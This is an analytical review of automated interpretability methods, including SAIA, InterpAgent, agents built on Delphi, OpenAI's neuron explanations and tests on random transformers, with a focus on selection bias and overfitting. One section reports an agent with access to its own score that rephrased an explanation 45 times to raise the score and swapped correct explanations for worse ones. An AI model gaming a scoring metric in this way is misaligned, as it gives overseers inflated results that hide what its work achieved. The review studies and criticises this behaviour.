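In each round, SAIA first runs experiments with MAIA-style tools until it reaches a conclusion, such as "this model detects teddy bears better in educational settings". A separate language model then writes ten image prompts that should produce high scores if the conclusion is right and ten that should produce low ones. An image generator makes the pictures, and the model under study scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, the search ends. Otherwise SAIA receives the images, prompts and scores,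 plus ten real images that score highly, and begins another round. In the teddy bear example, the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear, which led SAIA to a narrower hypothesis. The search has a limit of ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

SAIA first tests a conclusion on held-out images, generated after it wrote the conclusion. However, the search stops at the first successful test, which gives it more chances to succeed by luck, even if every test uses new images. For example, if an explanation predicts 70% of images correctly and passing a test requires at least 18 correct predictions out of 20, the chance of passing one test is 3.5%, but the chance of passing at least one of ten is 30%. SAIA compares average scores instead of counting correct predictions, so these figures only illustrate the effect. A final test on another set of images, after the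 search has stopped, would remove this bias.

The study appears to include such a test. Its main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of 20 generated images for which the explanation correctly predicts a high or low response. An appendix lists DALL·E 3 as the image generator for the evaluation, while the self-check uses Flux, which suggests that the two used separate images. The separation matters because the paper's main result is a steady rise in predictiveness over the rounds. If the plotted scores also decided when each search stopped, the average would rise even without better explanations, because searches that passed by luck would stop and keep their high scores while the others continued.

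Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models in which they had built a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. SAIA did better than both a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model and an ensemble of ten such agents, from which they kept the explanation with the highest predictiveness score. The ensemble comparison tests whether repeated attempts alone could explain the gain. It may have favored the ensemble, if the ensemble's reported score is the same one used to choose the winner. With 20 images, a true predictiveness of 0.70 and independent errors, the best of ten scores would be about 0.16 too high.

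In a separate comparison that did not depend on generated images, GPT-4 read the true dependence and two candidate descriptions, then chose the closer description. For strong dependences, it chose SAIA's description over those of the three competing methods 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This advantage is smaller than the plots of predictiveness might suggest, but it is harder to attribute to overfitting. In a small test with models that required two attributes at once, SAIA found both attributes in four of five cases, while the MAIA-style agent found both in none. When either attribute was sufficient, SAIA found both in only one of five cases, possibly because it stopped after finding one explanation that worked.

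### An agent with access to its own score

The least favourable results for a refinement loop come from a 2026 LessWrong post by Parkhamchuk and Payne. They began with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring one-shot explanations, and checked by hand its explanations of 50 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Nineteen explanations (38%) failed their criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the inputs of a feature that is easier to understand through its effect on the output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

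Their agent has tools for each kind of failure. It can write sentences that should or should not activate the feature, test pairs that differ in one respect, and amplify the feature to see how the model's output changes. It can also request a score for its current explanation at any time. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and evaluated all the automated explanations. People who work in interpretability wrote a third set using Neuronpedia's tools.

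| Mean score on 27 features | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot (Delphi) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent and Delphi each scored best on 13 features, and the human experts scored best on one. The post does not say whether the final scores used any of the same examples as the agent's scoring tool. Any overlap would have favoured the agent, but it still did not beat the one-shot explanations.

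The agent's behaviour shows how a search for explanations can turn into an attempt to raise the score. For one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments. It then stopped experimenting and rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row, which brought an improvement of 2%. Luck alone could produce a gain of that size. If the scoring set had 100 examples, accuracy was about 73% and the rephrasings had a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the best of the 45 would score about three points above their average even if it were no better than the rest. In other runs, the agent found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one.

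A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several explanation strategies and keeping the highest-scoring result. It used the best-of-several search from the previous section, with no reasoning about why an explanation failed. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that every approach they tried ended up gaming the scoring method.

They also suggest that the scores may have a ceiling that depends on the feature, since even careful human explanations did not raise them. The human results could also mean that the LLM judge has trouble applying qualified explanations. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The researchers checked the explanations by hand and found the human ones more accurate, although they had written the quality criteria themselves. If they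 are right, optimising the score would make explanations worse even with unlimited data, because the error comes from the judge.

The agent produced better explanations of some features on which Delphi had failed. For instance, Delphi attributed one feature's activations to the word "on", while the agent correctly identified nouns related to television. Parkhamchuk and Payne picked these features because the one-shot explanation was wrong, so the agent had more room to improve on it than it would for a typical feature.

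### How InterpAgent ranks its explanations

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report more favourable results on many more features. In their system, InterpAgent, FeatureFinder finds features related to a topic and FeatureExplainer explains them.

FeatureExplainer starts from a one-shot explanation based on a feature's strongest activations. It creates 24 test cases, runs them through the model and scores the explanation on seven metrics:

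- Detection $F_1$ uses five activating examples and five others.
- Fuzzing uses up to five activating examples.
- Surprisal compares a language model's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well activating and non-activating examples fit the explanation.
- Embedding similarity measures whether the explanation's text is closer to the activating examples than to the others, according to a model that represents sentences as vectors.
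- A p-value tests whether activations are higher on the activating examples.
- Cohen's $d$ expresses the same difference in standard deviations.
- A language model gives the explanation an overall rating out of 10.

The system ranks all the explanations on each metric and averages the ranks. If $r_m(h)$ is the rank of explanation $h$ on metric $m$, its final score is

$$\bar r(h)=\frac17\sum_{m=1}^{7}r_m(h),$$

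and the lowest value wins. The agent looks at the metrics on which an explanation did badly and writes a revision, which must differ from earlier attempts. In the main experiment it made up to four. It can stop sooner if the leading explanation stays the same, the average rank improves by less than 0.5 and new negative examples reveal no further errors.

Averaging ranks puts very different metrics on a common scale, but it discards the size of each difference. A lead of 0.01 in embedding similarity can count as much as a lead of 0.75 in fuzzing. Two of the seven metrics, the p-value and Cohen's $d$, also put explanations in nearly the same order, because the $t$ statistic behind the p-value equals $d\sqrt{n/2}$ with $n$ examples in each group. The average therefore effectively counts the same comparison twice.

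Separately, the fuzzing metric, as the appendix defines it, can penalize precise explanations. The system highlights one or two random tokens and gives credit when the language model agrees that they caused the activation. Random tokens usually don't cause it, so a language model given a precise explanation will often be right to disagree. The standard version avoids this by mixing correct highlights with incorrect ones.

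The paper describes the test examples in three ways. In the main text, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the current explanation is right, plus 12 matched controls. An appendix defines the metrics on prompts that did and did not activate the feature, and divides the 24 cases into positive, negative, edge and adversarial. The system prompt for the ranking tool has it fetch examples from Neuronpedia. Explanations are comparable only if they are scored on the same examples. Cohen's $d$ depends only on activations, so it would be identical for every explanation of a feature if the examples were the same. In the paper's first case study it ranges from -0.72 to 2.53, so at least this metric must have been computed on different examples for different explanations.

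A better explanation can score lower than a worse one under these conditions because its controls may be harder to rule out. For example, the controls for "French text" might be English sentences, which are easy to tell apart from French, while the controls for the more precise "informal French" might be formal French sentences, which are hard to tell apart from informal ones.

The same case study shows how noisy the metrics are. Two almost identical revised explanations describe informal French syntax and colloquial language in discussions of technology, one using the word "expressions" and the other "phrases". Activations were 1.39 standard deviations higher on the positive examples for the first explanation, but 0.72 standard deviations lower for the second. Because the two explanations mean the same thing, a difference this large must come mostly from the choice of test prompts.

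### Why a refined explanation should win 80% of the time by chance

For each feature, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando checked whether the one-shot baseline explanation or one of the refinements ranked highest. A refinement ranked highest for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They interpret this as a consistent improvement over one-shot explanations.

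However, the baseline is one candidate and the refinements are up to four. Suppose that all five are interchangeable, in the sense that refinement makes an explanation neither better nor worse on average. By symmetry, each has a probability of $1/5$ of ranking first. The baseline then loses with probability

$$1-\frac15=\frac45=80\%.$$

This holds for any metrics, any amount of noise and any correlation between the scores, as long as the procedure treats the candidates alike and breaks ties evenly. The results for Gemini and Claude are very close to what chance would give. Claude's refinements won for 50 of 60 features, compared with 48 expected by chance on average, with a standard deviation of about three.

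An appendix gives the share of features for which each candidate ranked first:

| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | Refinement 1 | Refinement 2 | Refinement 3 | Refinement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
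| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Five interchangeable candidates | | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For Gemini at layer 17, the one-shot explanation won 20.5% of the time, and the four refinements each won between 17.5% and 24.5%. A chi-squared test of these counts against equal shares gives a p-value of about 0.51, so differences this large would be common if all five explanations were equally likely to win. Win rates also do not improve steadily from one refinement to the next, though Claude's rise slightly.

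With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot explanation won almost twice as often as it would if all candidates had an equal chance. If every feature had four refinements, the typical refinement ranked below this one-shot baseline. But the loop could stop early, and the paper does not report how many refinements each feature received. Early stopping might account for part of the excess, because a baseline that competes with only one refinement should win half the time by chance.

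The win rate therefore doesn't show whether refinement improves explanations. Noisy metrics can hide an improvement because they push all the shares towards 20%, and so can tests that differ between explanations.

The search could also be useful even if refinements are no better than one-shot explanations on average. The quality of explanations varies, and choosing the best of five gives a real gain if the scores contain some information about quality. Suppose true scores vary between candidates with standard deviation $\tau$, and measurement adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The winner of $k$ candidates then scores above the average by

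$$m_k\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum from the previous section. On average, a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real, and the rest is selection bias. If $\tau$ is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.10, the best of five appears to be 13 points better than average and is really 2.6 points better. A one-shot explanation would still lose 80% of the time, so the same win rate is compatible with a modest real gain or with none.

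### Other evidence for InterpAgent

The case study of the French feature supports refinement better than the win rates do, because refinement corrected an error large enough to see without any ranking. The baseline one-shot explanation was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", which doesn't mention French, even though the feature activated most strongly on informal French. The baseline's Cohen's $d$ was exactly 0 and its p-value was 1, as would happen if none of its test prompts activated the feature. All four refinements identified the language.

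In the paper's second case study, by contrast, the one-shot explanation, "Terms related to medical research and methodologies", ranked above all four refinements but below another hypothesis, "Coding snippets and equations". InterpAgent reported that the feature probably responds to several unrelated patterns, which is more useful than one confident explanation. Two examples cannot show how often refinement helps, but they suggest that it can add an important condition the first explanation missed, and that it helps less when no short explanation fits.

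Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also amplified a feature that they interpret as Spanish language and culture while the model completed the sentence "Hello, my name is". The continuation changed from one about Michael at the University of Iowa to one about Carlos at the University of Costa Rica. This is good evidence that the feature has something to do with Spanish, because the effect appeared on a prompt unrelated to the search for an explanation. However, the test does not distinguish the refined explanation from a simpler one such as "Spanish".

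A further experiment used a small transformer trained on Python code, with most of its weights set to zero to make its neurons easier to interpret. FeatureFinder identified two of the four neurons that other researchers had found by hand in circuits for closing quotation marks. One of the neurons it missed responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so it could not distinguish the prompt categories. The other involved a kind of activation that FeatureFinder did not measure. This agreement with independent work supports the discovery method but does not test refinement.

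FeatureExplainer then tested the top neuron in 14 categories of Python syntax. For each neuron, a language model wrote an explanation and new prompts that should or should not activate it. Mean accuracy was 75%, and 12 of the 14 neurons exceeded 50%. The reported accuracies are consistent with 16 prompts per neuron. With that many prompts, guessing would score above 50% on about five or six of the 14 neurons, so chance is unlikely to explain 12. Many of these explanations therefore predict activations on new prompts, but without the same test on one-shot explanations, we can't estimate how much refinement added.

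### Whether FeatureFinder's features were tested on new prompts

FeatureFinder compares a feature's activations on different groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages. It runs a rank-based significance test on every feature, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false discoveries, and requires a minimum effect size. For five language families, it found 8,353 candidate features, and an LLM judge kept 69 of them.

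The paper calls these 69 features validated and then reports another test, in which they activated significantly more on prompts from their own category than on random controls ($p<10^{-4}$). It does not state that these prompts were different from the ones used to find the features. The language test used 500 prompts per language, which is also FeatureFinder's default maximum for discovery. If the prompts were the same, the result was almost guaranteed, because FeatureFinder had selected each feature for a significant difference in activation between those groups.

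Correcting for multiple tests gives some protection even without new prompts, and a feature that clearly separates Slavic from Germanic text will probably do so again. But the correction protects only if the groups do not depend on the activations. According to an appendix, the pipeline tests features "per cluster", where a cluster is a group of prompts with similar activations. Clustering prompts by their activations and then testing those same activations for differences can produce very small p-values even in random data. This problem does not arise if the comparison used the original language labels.

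FeatureFinder includes an optional permutation test, a kind of null run, but it is off by default and the paper reports no results from it. A simpler check would be to generate a second set of prompts for each language and measure the 69 features on them.

### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test of refinement has to separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of having more candidates. For each feature, researchers would produce three explanations with the same language model:

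1. A single one-shot explanation.
2. The best of five one-shot explanations, written independently and ranked on the scoring set.
3. The best of one initial explanation and four refinements, ranked in the same way on the same scoring set.

They would then fix all three and score them on the same held-out examples. These should include weak and strong activations, as well as inactive examples that resemble the active ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses such inactive sentences because they expose explanations that are too broad. A judge from a different model family would reduce overfitting to the scorer.

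The difference between the single explanation and the best of five measures what selection adds, and the difference between the best of five and the refined explanation measures what feedback adds. If feedback adds close to nothing, the loop has no advantage over asking the same question five times and keeping the best answer. Among the studies here, Li and colleagues' ensemble of ten agents comes closest to this design, and it is the main reason to take SAIA's gain seriously.

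Comparisons between the loop and one-shot explanation should include cost. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that, with GPT-4o mini, the loop used 13 language model calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, while a one-shot explanation used one call and 727 tokens. The loop's tokens would be enough to generate 23 one-shot explanations, not counting the tokens needed to score them. Still, the loop costs only $0.006 per feature, so even a small real gain could justify it.

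A few hundred features can be enough to compare two methods. Suppose each explanation is scored on 50 held-out examples with accuracy near 70%, the scores of two explanations of the same feature have a correlation of 0.5, and the true difference between methods varies by five points from feature to feature. With 300 features, as in the Gemini experiment, the standard error of the average difference would be about half a percentage point, so a gain of two or three points would be easy to detect.

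### The systems compared

| System | Who proposes | What is scored, and on which data | What is fed back | When it stops | Does the reported score come from data the search used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | Beam search, with no language model | Overlap between a formula and a neuron's activations on a labelled dataset | The ten best formulas | At a maximum formula length | Yes for the 68% gain; the altered images and sentences were new |
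| OpenAI's revision step | GPT-4 | Correlation between simulated and real activations on text excerpts | Activations on possible counterexamples | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| MAIA | A language model with image tools | No score during the search; the agent reads activations on real, generated and edited images | Images and activations | When the agent is confident | No; Li and colleagues scored their MAIA-style agent afterwards on generated images |
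| SAIA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference in response between images that should score high and low, with new images in each round | Images, prompts and scores | When the difference is large enough, or after ten rounds | Probably not, since the final evaluation used a different image generator |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Delphi's scoring methods, on activations from a text corpus | Scores, activations on test sentences and effects on output | When the agent decides to finish | Not stated in the post |
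| InterpAgent, explanations | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet | Average rank on seven metrics, with 24 test cases | Weak metrics and failed cases | After four refinements, or earlier if the ranking is stable | Yes; the win rate uses the ranking that guides the search |
| InterpAgent, FeatureFinder | Statistical tests on all features | Difference in activation between groups of prompts | Nothing | After one pass and screening by an LLM judge | Not stated for language features; the Python neurons had new prompts |

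## Tests of high-scoring explanations on new inputs and untrained models

An explanation can score well in a search and still fail on other inputs, so several research groups have retested high-scoring explanations. Some used new sentences or another collection of text, and others ran the same scoring methods on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Most of the explanations were one-shot, so the results are weak evidence about adaptive overfitting, but they show how misleading a good score can be even before any refinement.

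### New sentences for OpenAI's best explanations

Huang and colleagues ran an early controlled test in 2023, using GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 with OpenAI's method. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, somewhat more than OpenAI's announcement suggests, and sampled 300.

The researchers built two sets of test sentences for each explanation. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. If the explanation is right, the neuron should activate on all 20. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether the explanation covered it. Any activation above zero counted. A manual check found that more than 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

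Mean precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons activated on about two thirds of the text their explanations covered. Mean recall was 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the text that activated the neurons. The mean $F_1$ was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired each explanation with a random neuron. The explanations therefore contain information about their neurons, but anyone relying on them would make many mistakes.

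Some of the mistakes suggest a better explanation. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not activate on days of the week that did not follow "on". Another, supposedly for "small or minor changes", responded about as strongly to big or major changes. In most cases, though, the activations that an explanation missed had no clear connection to it.

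Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that affect the model's output. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a group of neurons represents the year, then copying their activations from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. For each of several concepts, such as numbers and locations, they ranked neurons by the score of the relevant explanation and replaced the activations of the top-ranked ones. Except on numbers, this changed the output as intended about as often as replacing random neurons did.

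Ranking neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept worked much better, so influential neurons did exist. However, that ranking used activations on the test prompts, which gave it an advantage over the explanation scores. The causal failure is also not evidence of overfitting, because a phrase can describe a neuron's inputs perfectly even if the neuron has little effect on the output. Huang and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to models with other architectures.

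### How much of the shortfall selection could explain

Part of the shortfall is probably selection bias. OpenAI scored each explanation on ten excerpts, and the 300 neurons came from the top 0.6% of scores, so some of them were there by luck. Suppose the average neuron scores 0.20, the selected neurons average 0.85, and noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores. By the formula in the previous section, a fifth of the selected neurons' 0.65 lead would be luck, so the same explanations would average about 0.72 on ten new excerpts of the same kind.

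The low precision mostly reflects a change in the kind of input, though, rather than selection. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences to fit each explanation, and such sentences would seldom appear in a small random sample. Selection inflates a score by exploiting noise in what the score measures, and OpenAI's score hardly measured precision. Five random excerpts seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad, as in the earlier example of "the years 2000 and 2001".

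The kind of input also affects recall. Half of OpenAI's excerpts contained a neuron's strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues counted weak activations too. Explanations written from the strongest activations are often too narrow to cover the weak ones. The change of metric adds to the difference, because correlation gives the most weight to large activations, while $F_1$ treats all activations above the threshold alike.

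Among the 300 neurons, $F_1$ had a correlation of -0.1 with OpenAI's score. The correlation could be weak because the differences between high scores were mostly luck. But a narrow range of scores also tends to weaken correlations, and these scores were all between 0.8 and 1. A better test would re-score the 300 explanations with OpenAI's own method on ten new excerpts each. Only the excerpts would change, so any fall in the average score would measure selection bias.

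### Metrics that miss overly broad explanations

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) attribute the gap between OpenAI's scores and the low $F_1$ to how OpenAI sampled excerpts. They tested 18 metrics by damaging a correct explanation and checking whether its score fell.

In these tests of scoring metrics, an explanation is a list of labels that mark which inputs it covers. Deleting about half of the positive labels at random imitates an explanation that is too narrow. Adding positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many imitates one that is too broad. A metric passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every test. The tests covered real neurons in vision and language models and simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

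| Metric | Score fell with half the labels missing | Score fell with twice as many labels | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% of neurons | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| $F_1$ | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Pearson correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Pearson correlation, half top-activating and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

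Pearson correlation passes easily on random inputs but fails when half of the inputs are top-activating ones, as in OpenAI's scoring. With that sampling, doubling an explanation's coverage made no noticeable difference to the correlation for about 40% of real neurons.

This happens because most neurons and features are rarely active. Detection scoring has the same weakness if its inactive excerpts are chosen at random, even when it reports $F_1$. If a feature activates on one excerpt in 1,000, an explanation that matches all of those excerpts plus an equal number of inactive ones has an $F_1$ of 0.67 over the whole corpus. In a test with 20 random inactive excerpts, it would still get an $F_1$ of 1 about 98% of the time, even if the judge applied the explanation perfectly.

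A refinement loop that maximises such a score can keep adding alternatives to an explanation with almost no penalty. New excerpts sampled in the same way would not expose the problem, because they would contain equally few counterexamples. Collecting a modest number of extra excerpts would not fix this fault in the scoring method.

Tests that rely on generated inputs have the opposite bias. Suppose a neuron activates on all cats and the explanation is "black cats". Every generated picture of a black cat activates the neuron, so the explanation looks right, and the test doesn't reveal that the neuron also activates on other cats. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favour explanations that are too specific and should not be used alone. This is a concern for SAIA, the agent that checks its conclusions on generated images. It matters less for the $F_1$ results on GPT-2 XL, because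 half of that test used activations found in a corpus.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Adding random labels is an artificial kind of error, although the results were almost the same with real broader categories. In a separate experiment on neurons with known functions, the researchers measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation on random inputs scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, while the version with top-activating inputs scored 0.66.

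### One neuron in four collections of text

A sound metric still gives misleading results if all the inputs come from one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered this when they tried to confirm their own interpretations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In text from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were mostly about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

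The researchers then ran a blind test with about 625,000 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two selections from Wikipedia, and novels. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time, without knowing whether these were top-activating or random, and noted any pattern they found. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
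|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top activations along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top-activating sentences were therefore mostly real. But they changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern for a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron has a special role.

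Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the highest activations in each dataset come from different regions. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and the far end of almost any direction tends to contain a cluster of related sentences. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that are not there. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40.

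Some patterns held in all four datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show such a trend in one dataset, but almost none would in all four if the datasets are independent. The neurons therefore have some general meaning, but the top-activating sentences from one dataset are a poor guide to it.

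This is overfitting to a corpus. It can happen without any search or noisy scores, and another sample of Quora questions would have confirmed the song explanation. The study was narrow, using human annotators, a few dozen directions and one activation vector per sentence. Its main experiments covered only BERT's last layer, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem. The researchers recommend testing on several datasets, and this advice holds however common the illusion is in other models.

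### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether explanation scores depend on a model having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activations of five versions:

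- the ordinary trained model
- the same model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a version randomised in the same way, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the matching output weights
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

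In the control, a word has a different vector every time it occurs, so the activations carry no consistent information about which words are in the text.

For each SAE, the researchers picked 100 features at random. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the explanations and judged them, mainly by fuzzing. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

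For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and the control scored close to chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The results held when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text or changed the SAEs' settings. However, the gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models. Heap and colleagues point out that earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. Another earlier study, on models of chess games, found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

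Random transformers get high scores because their activations still differ from word to word. Each token enters the network as a fixed vector, and the random weights transform it in a fixed way, so the same word tends to produce similar activations wherever it appears, and an SAE can find a direction for it. One feature in a randomised model activated on the word "tasks" in sentences about online rewards and about mitochondria. A feature like this is easy for a language model to explain, and the explanation is easy for a judge to apply.

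To measure how far features depend on single words, the researchers calculated the share $p_t$ of each feature's total activation that fell on token $t$ in its top examples, and from these shares the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t.$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that activates on only one token and about 2.3 for a feature whose activations are spread evenly over ten tokens. It rose in the later layers of the trained models, while in the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. In the randomised models, features with higher entropy also had worse explanations. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different words and still easy to explain, and the average score did not show this difference.

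Heap and colleagues used one family of models, one text collection, and one model to write and judge explanations. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models, and they call their entropy measure preliminary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a later paper on random baselines, cites their study under an earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The current title fits the evidence better because it is about the metrics.

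### Why a high score on a random model is not overfitting

"Activates on the word *tasks*" is a true statement about a feature of the random model, and it would score just as well on a million new excerpts, so these results do not prove that automated explanations fit noise. The researchers picked the features at random and did not refine the explanations in response to scores, so neither selection bias nor adaptive overfitting can account for the results.

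The score measures whether a phrase predicts activations, so it is a mistake to treat a high average score as evidence that an SAE has recovered concepts the model learned in training. A claim about learning would need a different metric. Adaptive overfitting is a separate problem, which would appear as lower scores on new inputs than on the scoring dataset and could occur in both trained and random models.

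The noise control is more useful for studying overfitting because no explanation in terms of words can correctly describe its activations. One-shot explanations scored close to chance on it. Running a propose-score-refine loop on the same activations would show how much repeated attempts can raise the score when no such explanation is correct.

### Random networks as a statistical baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses appeared to show activity related to the emotions in the pictures because they tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation.

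The paper's opening example closely resembles the original. The researchers fed 300 film-review sentences to a BERT model with random weights and tested many components of its activations for correlation with whether each review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. This is selection bias, which the researchers expect a correction for multiple tests to remove.

Their other experiments are harder to dismiss. They trained probes, simple models that predict a property of the text from a network's activations, on a trained network and on 100 random versions of it. If $T$ is the probe's performance on the trained network and $T_b$ its performance on random version $b$, the p-value is

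$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1},$$

where $B$ is the number of random versions. With 100 of them, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The random versions of this model kept the trained embeddings, which explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. Comparing a trained network with random ones can therefore confirm that it has learned something, as well as cast doubt on it.

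Cross-validation tested all the probes on sentences or place names left out of their training. Testing on held-out data does not prevent this kind of false conclusion, because the information is in the activations. The film reviews contain words such as "great" and "awful", and a random network passes on some trace of them. A comparison with random networks shows how much training the network adds, and that amount depends on which weights the researchers randomise. These experiments used probes, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations written in words. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

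According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a more fundamental problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. In the paper's smallest example, an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ reproduces every output, and so does one containing only $B$, so both would score perfectly on any number of held-out inputs, and a search could return either. Interventions can rule out both. If a researcher forces $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the $B$-only circuit predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the $A$-only circuit in the same way, leaving the circuit that contains both components.

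## Tests against known answers

To measure how often a system finds the right explanation, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They can build such cases or reuse parts of real networks that people have explained by hand. Tests on new inputs can show that an explanation is wrong, but they can't measure how often the system is right.

### Functions with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 small functions for testing automated explanation systems. A thousand take numbers, a thousand take strings of letters, and the rest take words. The word functions use a language model, Vicuna, to simulate a neuron that responds to a concept such as road transport, or a module that stores facts such as countries' capitals. Some functions have complications that also occur in real networks, such as responding to two unrelated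 concepts, adding random noise to the output, or returning the capital of every country except those in Asia.

An agent can run a function on any inputs it chooses but cannot see the code. It revises its hypothesis as results come in and then writes a description. For numeric functions it also writes code $g$ to imitate the true function $f$. The code passes if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^2\right]}<0.1$$

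for inputs between -128 and 128. To score a description in words, a second language model reads it and picks which of three examples fits, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code passed for 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions. Its verbal descriptions of the string functions scored 82%, largely because the two wrong examples in that test come from other functions, so a vague description is often enough to rule them out.

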